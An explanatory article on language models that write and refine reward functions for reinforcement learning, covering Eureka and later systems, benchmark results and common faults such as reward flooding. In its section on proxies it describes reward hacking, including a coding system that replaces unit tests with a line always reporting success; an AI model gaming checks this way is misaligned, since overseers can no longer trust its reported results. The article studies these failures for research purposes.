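# Rewards and objectives written by language models, and the safety of autonomous optimisation

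## What does it mean for a language model to design a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as high a score as possible. A reward function, usually a short piece of code, scores each step of the program's behaviour. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk, build game-playing programs and train language models. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the reward function by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write it instead. This matters for safety because a trained system does whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what its designers meant.

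### A key, a door and a goal

In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a common test problem, an agent (the learning program) must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square on a grid. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the agent stands, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The agent observes only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. It chooses among a handful of actions, such as turning, stepping forward or picking something up, and each action leads to a new state and a reward.

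In Door Key, the reward is zero at every step except the last step of a successful attempt, when it equals 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). An agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps gets 0.55.

Training produces a policy, a mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward r that arrives after t steps counts as γᵗ × r, where γ is the discount factor, usually set just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 0.37.

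Door Key has what the field calls a sparse reward, which is hard to learn from. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, every failed attempt at such a task earns the same total, so the agent cannot tell which failures came close. After a success, it still has to work out which of its many steps deserved the credit. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 3,000 practice attempts with only the sparse reward. The agents ended up succeeding 99.8% of the time on a five-by-five grid, but 2.3% of the time on an eight-by-eight grid with the same rules.

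The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that the agent can learn a task whose final success is rare. A typical example from Wang and colleagues is a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. Such bonuses can change what the agent learns. Suppose an engineer mistakenly gives the 0.2 at every step on which the agent holds the key, rather than once. An agent that holds the key for 100 steps then collects 20 points (about 12.7 after discounting), while reaching the goal gives at most 1 and ends the attempt. The best policy under that reward is to hold the key and delay reaching the goal for as long as the time limit allows. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most shaping in practice does not take that form.

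### The reward and the score that judges it

In that example, training maximises the reward, and the engineer then measures how often the agent reaches the goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalised this distinction. They called the second measure fitness, by analogy with evolution, and asked which reward function would lead an agent to the highest fitness.

Write R for a reward function, π(R) for the policy that comes out of training on R, and F for the fitness function, which takes a record of behaviour and returns a single score. The reward design problem is then:

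> Among all candidate reward functions, choose the R for which F(π(R)) is highest.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives a fuller version that averages F over a range of environments, so that the chosen reward works wherever the key is. The policies are trained only on R, and F is used afterwards to compare them and decide which reward to keep.

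F itself can serve as the reward, but Singh and colleagues showed that a different reward can lead to higher fitness. They used a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the last two values is a small penalty for thirst, which is not part of F. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward contained such a penalty. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because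 some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the agent hardly ate.

In the 2010 article's second case, the food sits inside boxes. F counted only food eaten, yet the best of 54,000 candidate rewards also rewarded the agent for opening boxes. This held even when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, because the agent used that time to learn its way around. A good reward can therefore be quite different from the fitness function it serves. Writing R and writing F are also separate tasks, and a system may automate the first while leaving the second to people.

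### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. R is a proxy for F, and F is normally itself a proxy for an intention that nobody has written down in full. "Reaches the goal square" is a fair summary of what people want from Door Key, but "runs as fast as possible" is a much poorer one for a walking robot.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or an evaluator without achieving what it was meant to measure. An evaluator is the program or model that computes the fitness score or grades an output; some authors call it a verifier or a grader. The agent that loiters with the key is one example of reward hacking. *Reward Function Design*, an online introduction to the subject, gives two more. A boat in the video game *Coast Runners* ran up a high score in a way its designers did not want, and a coding system rewarded for passing unit tests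 can replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a reward function as a ranking of all possible policies by expected reward. The true objective also ranks them. If the two rankings order a pair of policies differently, training can increase the reward while moving from the policy that is better under the true objective to the one that is worse.

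Checking the proxy against examples is only a limited safeguard. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward learned from data can have a low error on that data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available. This happens mainly because training changes the agent's behaviour, which takes it into situations the data did not cover.

### Why people want to hand the job over

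Designing a reward by hand is slow. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes how an engineer might do it for a simulated humanoid that should travel far. The engineer starts with a simple reward, such as distance covered, trains a policy and watches the result. The humanoid may flail its arms as it runs, or roll along the ground. The engineer then adds a term that penalises energy use or rewards an upright torso, adjusts the weights of the terms and trains again, repeating the process until the behaviour looks acceptable.

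Nearly everyone designs rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed only 24 practitioners, but 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey as finding that 89% considered their rewards suboptimal. However, the questionnaire asked about the trained agent's behaviour, and four of the 24 respondents had noticed nothing suboptimal, which would put the share nearer 83%. Seven respondents had seen an agent exploit a loophole.

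Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to design a reward for a version of Hungry-Thirsty. The sparse reward worked well in this setting, but 97% of the participants shaped it anyway, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and 1.0 to being fed and not thirsty. This ranking of situations seems sensible, but the reward fails when added up over time because the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking forever. Most of the participants (83%) rated each situation by itself in this way, forgetting that the agent maximises the sum of its rewards.

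The same study found that a reward can work with one training algorithm and fail with another. One reward function produced a cumulative task score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A designer who changes the algorithm may have to restart the search for a reward, which is another reason to automate it.

Machines were doing some reward design long before language models. The experiments by Singh and colleagues automated a crude search through a fixed list of values. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated how small changes to the reward would affect fitness and adjusted the reward accordingly. The AutoRL system of Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents, each with a different weighting of the reward terms, and used their fitness scores to choose the next weights to try. On the humanoid task, with one of the two training algorithms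 tested, it outperformed tuning the algorithm's own settings by 489%. People had still chosen the terms, so the search could change how much an upright torso counted but could not introduce new terms.

At least one early evolutionary search covered whole reward programs, although Ma and colleagues describe such searches in general as confined to parameters inside ready-made templates. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming, an evolutionary search that repeatedly generates variants of a program, scores them, and generates new variants from the best. In Hungry-Thirsty, it found better rewards than the fixed-list search had, and it still worked well when he added irrelevant variables. But this was a toy grid with a few variables, and the search started without information about what any of them meant. A language model can read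 a description of the task, see that the simulator has a variable called "fingertip_pos", and guess that a hand has to keep its fingertips near the object it is turning.

### Who writes which part

In Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 writes the reward R, while the benchmark supplies the fitness function F. For the two-handed manipulation tasks, F records only success or failure. *REvolve* (2024) describes this reliance on a ready-made fitness function as a limitation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) aims to remove that reliance with a system called LEARN-Opt. Given a plain-language description of the machine and its task, LEARN-Opt uses language models to produce both the candidate rewards and the metrics that rank them.

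| Approach | Who writes the reward R | Who writes the fitness function F |
|---|---|---|
| Hand design | An engineer | An engineer, often informally |
| AutoRL (Faust and colleagues) | People choose the terms; a search sets the weights | People |
| Genetic programming (Niekum) | An evolutionary search | People |
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | A language model | People, through the benchmark |
| LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) | A language model | Language models, from a description by people |

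In the last row, unlike the others, the same kind of model writes both R and F, which matters for safety. One misreading of the task can then enter both, and the faulty reward may score well. When people write F, a reward that rests on a misreading will tend to score badly, and the search will drop it.

Besides rewards for robots and other controllers, a language model may write heuristics and loss functions, which change how a system searches or learns. A heuristic is a rule that guides a search towards good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. A loss function gives the number that a training process tries to make small. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (2022)*, a survey, reports that automated search has found learning rules that outperform hand-designed ones on difficult benchmarks. It has language models propose candidates, which are then selected by their measured performance.

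A model can also write an evaluator for training other models, such as a set of unit tests for a coding system or a marking scheme for written answers. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) cites DR Tulu, which uses reinforcement learning with evolving marking schemes for research tasks. A mistake in such an evaluator can shape the behaviour of a general-purpose language model, whereas a mistake in a robot's reward usually affects one skill.

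Designing a reward is different from using a model as the judge. Cardenoso and Caarls describe earlier systems in which a language model looks at the agent's situation and returns the reward itself, or an image model measures how closely the current scene matches a written goal. In these systems, the reward is the model's output each time, and there is no separate code to read. A written reward function stays fixed once written, so people can inspect it and run it on new cases without calling the model again. The two approaches are often combined. A marking scheme usually needs a model to apply it, and in LEARN-Opt, language models both write the reward code and judge the candidates.

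## How does a language model write and improve a reward function?

Most systems that write rewards with a language model follow the pattern of Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4 in 2023. The language model writes a batch of reward functions, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one, and the fitness function F scores the policies. The language model then rewrites the best reward function in the batch, using a short report on how the policy's training went.

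### One round of Eureka

GPT-4 receives a sentence describing the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and part of the simulator's source code. A script cuts the code down to the lines that compute the robot's observations. These lines show which variables exist (the torso's position and velocity, the angle of each joint and so on) but not the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote. GPT-4 also receives general instructions, which are the same for every task. They tell it to report each component of the reward separately and to use only variables that the simulator has, and they suggest exponentials for keeping values in a fixed range.

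From this material, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some crash, which is one reason to ask for so many. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. Each working program is then used in a complete training run with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and F scores the resulting policy.

A score alone does not show why a reward failed. Eureka therefore records the value of every reward component, along with F, at intervals during training, and turns the record into text. Ma and colleagues call this reward reflection. The text comes with fixed advice to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero; to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training; and to bring any component that is far larger than the others back into range. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions of the round's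 best reward.

```
given: task description, environment code, fitness function F

repeat 5 times, starting afresh each time:
    context = instructions + task description + environment code
    for each of 5 rounds:
        ask the model for 16 reward programs, given the context
        for each program that runs:
            train a policy on it
            score the policy with F
        best = this round's highest-scoring program
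        context = starting context + best + its reward reflection

return the highest-scoring program from any round
```

That makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward programs for each task, and nearly as many training runs. The search is practical only because the simulator, IsaacGym, runs on graphics processors and can make training as much as 1,000 times faster. Each of the five searches took less than a day on a machine with eight of these processors. Eureka also takes two shortcuts that make it somewhat less reliable. It trains each candidate only once, so a mediocre reward can reach the next round through a lucky run. It also shows the model only the latest round's winner, even if an earlier round produced a better one.

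### A worked edit

One of the published examples concerns a simulated five-fingered hand that must turn an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. F counts the targets it reaches in a row. The best reward of the first round had a single component:

> rotation reward = exp(−20 × d)

Here d is 0 when the object matches the target orientation and rises towards 1 as the two move apart. The policy scored 9.29. In the reflection, the component rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed at about that level, while the number of successes kept climbing. GPT-4 replied that the component seemed mostly adequate, and suggested a penalty for spinning the object too fast, to make the behaviour more stable:

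> penalty = exp(−10 × (ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise

In this formula, ω is the object's angular speed. The new reward was the rotation reward minus the penalty, and the score rose to 10.43.

The formula does not match GPT-4's description of it. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, but it falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5 and to 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so the fastest spinning is barely penalised. Eureka kept the edit because the score went up. Each candidate was trained only once, so some of the rise may be luck.

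In another edit to a rotation reward, the model raised the constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, added a speed penalty, and repaired a term for the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. The original term added that distance to the reward, so keeping the fingers away from the object increased the reward. The new term, exp(−10 × distance), increases as the nearest fingertip gets closer. AutoRL could not have made this kind of repair because it could adjust only the weights.

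The reflection is especially useful when reward components have very different scales. On a running task, the humanoid's speed bonus, exp(speed), grew from about 1 to more than 200 during training, while its posture bonus stayed around 3.3. GPT-4 changed the speed bonus to exp(speed ÷ 5), which reduces a bonus of 204 to about 2.9. It also added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

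### What the search found

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as the benchmark designers' own on 24 tasks (83%), made up of all nine that came with IsaacGym and 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks. Ma and colleagues describe this as outperforming human experts, but the count includes ties. The average normalised improvement was 52%, on a scale where a policy trained directly on F scores 0 and one trained on the human reward scores 1.

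The normalised score can exaggerate an improvement when the human reward and F achieve similar results, because it divides by the difference between them. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, one Eureka reward reached a normalised score of 11.98. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same task in *RF-Agent*, the human reward achieved only 0.11 and F itself 0.04. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which removes most of this distortion from the 52%.

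The benchmark's training settings favoured the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its rewards from hundreds of candidates by their scores on F, the same metric used to measure the 52% gain. F was also crude for some tasks. In one, two hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F checks only whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket. Starting from the human-written reward, Eureka raised success on this task from 11% to 91%, but a policy can earn that score without pouring any water.

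The feedback helped more than extra attempts alone. Writing 32 rewards at once gave worse results than writing two rounds of 16. When the model saw only the values of F, without reward reflection, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for more complex robots.

Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers, which Ma and colleagues say had not been done before. People still planned the training, in which the hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the sequence from scratch, with the same reward, could not complete a single cycle.

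Ma and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 was just reproducing familiar rewards. They computed the Eureka reward and the human reward for the situations that arose during training, then measured the correlation between the two. Most of the correlations were weak, and they tended to fall as the tasks got harder. A few were negative, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward and −0.26 for a hand-rotation reward with a normalised score of 1.45. They conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. The correlations are good evidence that the rewards were not copies, but weaker evidence of new behaviour, because two rewards can give very different numbers at each step and still favour the same policy. Potential-based shaping, for example, is designed to change the reward at each step without changing which policy is best.

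### Earlier systems: templates and human corrections

Eureka's predecessors gave the model less freedom or relied more on people. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the robot's motion in words. In response to a second request, it turns the description into settings for ready-made reward terms. A typical term penalises the gap between the robot's height and a target height, and the model chooses the target and the term's weight. A planner then works out the robot's movements in real time, without training a policy, so the user can watch the result and ask for changes in plain language. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made skills.

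A template limits what the model can express. For their comparison, Ma and colleagues gave the template-based system terms from the human-written rewards where they could. It kept up on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on tasks with complex robot hands.

*Text2Reward* (2023) dropped the template and had a model write free-form reward code from a compact description of the environment. People can then ask for improvements. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, its rewards performed similarly to or better than expert-written ones in success rate and learning speed. Eureka replaced the human critic with F and the reflection, although people can still write the reflection themselves, as Ma and colleagues showed with a running humanoid.

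### Cheaper tests and better searches

Later systems mostly try to reduce the computation Eureka needs and improve on its rather simple search. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD and compares it with the three systems above on 12 manipulation tasks. The table gives the average number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used in one search, and the share of reward programs that failed to run.

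| System | Tokens | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2,311 | 6% |
| Text2Reward, without human feedback | 1,724 | 48% |
| Eureka | 662,883 | 17% |
| CARD | 14,182 | 12% |

In CARD, the language model writes one reward program at a time and revises it twice. The model gets a record of each reward component and step-by-step data from the trained policy's best and worst attempts, so it can compare what was rewarded in each. Before training on a revised reward, CARD uses it to score stored attempts from earlier rounds, which are marked as successes or failures. Successes should score higher. The comparison uses the average reward per step, because success usually ends an attempt early and a long failure could otherwise collect a larger total. If the reward ranks successes above failures less than 80% of the time, CARD skips the training run and reports the mismatch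 to the model.

CARD did as well as Eureka or better on all 12 tasks, and matched or beat the expert rewards on ten. A third round of revision made performance considerably worse on two tasks. The test before training covers only stored attempts, so it can miss new behaviour that a policy may learn from the new reward.

EvoNav, by Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to robots that move through crowds, where training is especially slow. It judges candidates in three stages:

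1. Each candidate ranks a stored set of robot journeys by the reward they would earn. A fixed rule also ranks them, putting success first and collisions last. The candidate's score is the correlation between the two rankings, which takes minutes of ordinary computing and no training.
2. The candidates that emerge from this search train small, cheap policies, and the model revises each reward in the light of several measures of behaviour.
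3. Full training follows, for only a few rounds.

In the less predictable of two simulated crowds, EvoNav's robots reached their goals 93.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for a leading method with a hand-written reward. Collisions also fell, but the robots spent 7.7% of the time intruding on pedestrians' space, up from 4.2% with the hand-written reward. Zhao and colleagues class intrusion as a secondary measure, though it may matter more to pedestrians.

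RF-Agent, the system of Gao and colleagues, changes how the search decides what to revise. Eureka always builds on the latest winner. RF-Agent keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, where each branch is a history of revisions, and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, to choose where to continue. At each fork it follows the reward with the highest priority:

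> priority = Q + λ × (√(2 log(Nₚ + 1) ÷ N) + v)

Q reflects the F scores of the reward and of the rewards that descend from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to this reward and Nₚ the number of visits to its parent, so the square root favours less-visited branches. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks during the search, which shifts effort from trying new branches to improving good ones. The model then edits the reward in one of five ways: changing its structure, adjusting its weights, borrowing from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reasoning from the branch's history, or writing a deliberately different one.

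With 80 candidates per task and the small model GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent's average normalised score on seven IsaacGym tasks was 1.70, against 0.63 for Eureka. With the stronger GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. The cabinet task also inflates these averages. Without it, the averages calculated from the published results are about 1.25 for RF-Agent and 0.8 for Eureka with GPT-4o-mini, and about 1.3 and 1.2 with GPT-4o. On these figures, a more sophisticated search helps most when the model is weak. Gao and colleagues give the number of training runs as the main limitation, and the search does not reduce it.

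Chang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) point out in *R2E* that when one of Eureka's rounds goes badly, the next round builds on the inferior reward. R2E therefore keeps a pool of the five best rewards from all rounds and gives the same model three sets of instructions, one for each role. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best reward, and the Evolver combines two rewards from the pool. In the second round, 12 candidates come from the Explorer and two from each of the other roles. By the fifth round, none come from the Explorer and eight come from each of the others. On one hand-rotation task, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average and the Guardian's 18.8, yet removing the Explorer made the final result worse on both tasks where Chang and colleagues tested this.

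In their comparison, which gave every system the same model and budget, the average normalised score was 2.49 for R2E, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. Without the cabinet task, the averages were about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1. The gains also level off with more rounds. Success at removing a pen's cap rose from 39% after one round to 90% after five, but only to 92% after seven. People still set the number of rounds in advance, and Chang and colleagues leave open how a system could decide when to stop.

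Some of the work does not need a language model. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward terms, but sets their weights with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing which values to test next.

### When the model writes F as well

In all of these systems, the standard of success comes from outside the model. It may be a formula in the benchmark, a label that marks an attempt as successful, or the judgement of a person watching. In LEARN-Opt, Cardenoso and Caarls have language models write the standard as well as the reward function. The user describes what the machine observes and which actions it can take, and states the task in one line, such as "Open the cabinet door". The system does not need the simulator's source code.

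In LEARN-Opt, a language model first writes eight candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and records its behaviour in a table, with a named column for every observation and action. A second agent, the planner, then works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it, such as average forward speed for a running robot. A third agent, the coder, turns the proposal into a Python function, checks that it works on the recorded data, and writes another function that ranks the candidates by this measure.

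Cardenoso and Caarls call this pair of functions an analyser. LEARN-Opt repeats the process until it has three analysers, each with its own metric, and the candidate reward with the most votes wins. The first agent receives the winning reward and its measurements, then writes eight variations for the next round. The three analysers stay the same throughout the search, so every round uses the same metrics.

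With GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, the best reward from ten runs beat both Eureka's best and the original human reward on three of five tasks. Some of the margins were within the noise, and the average run did worse than the original reward.

People still influence the outcome. Cardenoso and Caarls prepared the machine descriptions from existing documentation and source code, and a description can nearly contain the metric. In the pole-balancing description, the pole is upright when its angle is zero, and the human metric is the average squared difference between the angle and zero. They also used human metrics to choose the design. Over 150 sets of results, they checked how often the analysers' vote agreed with the human metric's choice, and found that three analysers with one metric each worked well. Giving each analyser more metrics made agreement worse.

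Human metrics also identified the best of the ten runs. A user without them would need another way to choose, and the choice matters a great deal when the average run is poor.

Cardenoso and Caarls also ran LEARN-Opt with human-written metrics in place of its own. The average speed of a running four-legged robot rose from 5.3 to 7.0, about the same as with the original reward, and a quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet tasks changed little, and the model's own metrics did slightly better on pole balancing.

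## How often do generated rewards fail, and in what ways?

Eureka and its successors discard most of the rewards that the language model writes, and their headline scores describe only the few they keep. Those scores don't show how well a reward works when someone uses the model's first answer. Wang and colleagues tested first answers and found that some were as good as a reward written by a person, while others were worse than no shaping.

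### First attempts on thirteen tasks

The 13 tasks were nine grid worlds from the same family as Door Key, two simulated robot arms that reach for a target, and two simulated robots that run or hop. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards. On each task, Wang and colleagues compared five ways to train the agent: with the task's own reward, the model's first attempt at shaping, a version the model had revised up to three times, shaping written by a person, and a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. Most results are averages over ten training runs, each with its own generated reward. The table gives success rates for six of the grid worlds and omits the unfamiliarity bonus.

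| Task | No shaping | First attempt | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Door Key, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key Corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock Pickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Lava Gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four Rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first attempt did worse than no shaping on three of the 13 tasks: Lava Gap, Four Rooms and the small Door Key grid. Judging by the published spread, the drops on Lava Gap and Four Rooms are both nearly three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop on the small Door Key grid is less certain. The person's reward did even worse on Four Rooms, so not every failure is specific to the language model. On two of the hardest grid worlds, every method stayed below 1%.

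Results also varied widely around the averages. On the large Door Key grid, the first attempts averaged 58.3% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which means many runs ended near 0% or 100%. A user would therefore tend to get a reward that either works or fails almost completely.

### Reward flooding and other faults

Wang and colleagues read the generated code to see what had gone wrong. One of the most damaging faults was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. The agent that loiters with the key is an example. If it earns a bonus b at each step, then over n steps, with discount factor γ, the bonus is worth:

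> b × (1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ)

A bonus of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, adds up to about 6.3, more than six times the maximum reward for reaching the goal.

Much smaller bonuses can cause the same problem. As the number of steps grows, the total from a bonus of b per step approaches b ÷ (1 − γ), which is 100 times the bonus when γ is 0.99, so a bonus of only 0.01 per step can come close to matching the goal reward. One of Haiku's first attempts on the large Door Key grid included such a bonus for holding the key, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time in a short trial run. After three revisions, which removed the bonus and changed several other terms, success in full training reached 99%. Another reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

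Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from collecting reward by loitering. It gives each state a value Φ and adds γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. Suppose Φ is 0.2 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the key then adds 0.198, and each further step with the key subtracts 0.002, so the agent gains nothing by loitering. Eureka and Text2Reward do not restrict their rewards to this form, so they do not guarantee this protection. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers either use the potential-based form or justify not using it.

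Other rewards failed because Haiku made errors about how the simulator works. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but Haiku sometimes got the numbering wrong. It also used variables missing from the documentation. When Wang and colleagues added a complete description of the actions and variables to the prompt, every reward that went into training passed an automatic check for such errors. The check can catch an invalid action number or an unknown variable, but not a valid one used incorrectly.

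Giving the reward more information did not always help. In a test with five runs per condition, Key Corridor agents succeeded 55.2% of the time when the reward could use text descriptions of events, such as a door opening, and 86.8% of the time when it could not. The generated code suggests that the descriptions led the model to write overly specific rules.

A third fault, shaping too weak to guide the agent, was rarer and harder to distinguish from a training failure. The code review was qualitative, so it does not show what share of rewards had each fault.

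### Bad rewards and unlucky training

A poor result can come from a bad reward or from an unlucky training run. If J is the success rate, its total variance splits into two parts:

> variance of J = variance between rewards + average variance between training runs on the same reward

To estimate the parts, Wang and colleagues took five generated rewards for each of four tasks. They trained an agent on each reward five times, once with each of the same five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. This gave 25 runs per task.

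On the large Door Key grid, differences between rewards accounted for about 96% of the variance, and the choice of seed for almost none. Rewards accounted for about half of the variance on Key Corridor, 19% for one of the reaching arms, and 7% for the hopping robot. These estimates are rough because each task had only five rewards. The 95% interval is 66% to 100% for Door Key and 0% to 90% for Key Corridor.

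On Door Key, then, training again with the same bad reward is unlikely to help, and the user needs a different one. The hopping robot mainly needed more training. With its ordinary reward, its score rose from 453 after 1,000 attempts to 882 after 1,600, while revising the reward led to a score of only 525 after the same total number of attempts.

### Does feedback repair a bad reward?

Revision may not account for all of the rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on the large Door Key grid, because the two conditions also had different prompts. When Haiku revised a reward, it received results from a trial run, automatic warnings about likely faults, and a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid. The prompt for the first attempt did not include the list.

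Wang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the feedback. With only the numerical results, the success rate was 68.6% on the large Door Key grid and 11.5% on Key Corridor, compared with 86.7% on Key Corridor with full feedback. Adding the fixed list, but not the automatic warnings, raised the rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit, especially on Key Corridor, seems to have come from general advice that a user could include from the start.

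In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave models the same advice and the same complete description of the simulator for the first attempt as for the revision. Each revised reward started from the first attempt it was compared with, and both used the same training seed. The comparison included ten such pairs for each of three models on two tasks.

| Model | Task | First attempt | After revision |
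|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Door Key, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Key Corridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Door Key, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Key Corridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Door Key, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Key Corridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold because running six tests raises the chance of a false positive. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so this does not show that revision is useless. For example, revision improved four runs for Opus 5 on Key Corridor and left six unchanged. With only four changes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, which is not significant even before the correction.

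With a more complete prompt than in the main experiment, Haiku's first attempts had a success rate about 21 points higher on each task, and Opus 5's did better still. Better prompts and stronger models seem to prevent many of the failures, though on Key Corridor, Opus 5's first attempts still did much worse than its revised rewards.

Automatic warnings can also make a reward worse. The program warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On Key Corridor, which does define success, the agents also did better without the warning (100% against 71%), although that test had only three runs per condition.

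Writing several rewards and keeping the best may work as well as diagnosing one. Wang and colleagues tried a small search in which Haiku wrote two rewards, revised the better one in two ways and kept the best. With the same budget of model calls and training, the search reached 98.4% on Door Key and 61.7% on Key Corridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with warnings. Neither difference was statistically significant.

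### What the best of many runs hides

Larger searches also produce many failures. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five tasks, and each run searched through dozens of candidate rewards. They then trained new policies on each run's final reward, with four seeds that the search had not used.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Average of ten runs | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
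| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Pole balancing, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

In Cardenoso and Caarls's tests, the average run did worse than the original reward on all five tasks, but the best run did better on four. They also ran Eureka ten times, and its average run did worse than the original reward on every task too. They conclude that users need several runs to find a good reward.

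A report that gives only the best result leaves out how many attempts it took. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a good reward, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one. The system may then look dependable even though nine runs in ten fail.

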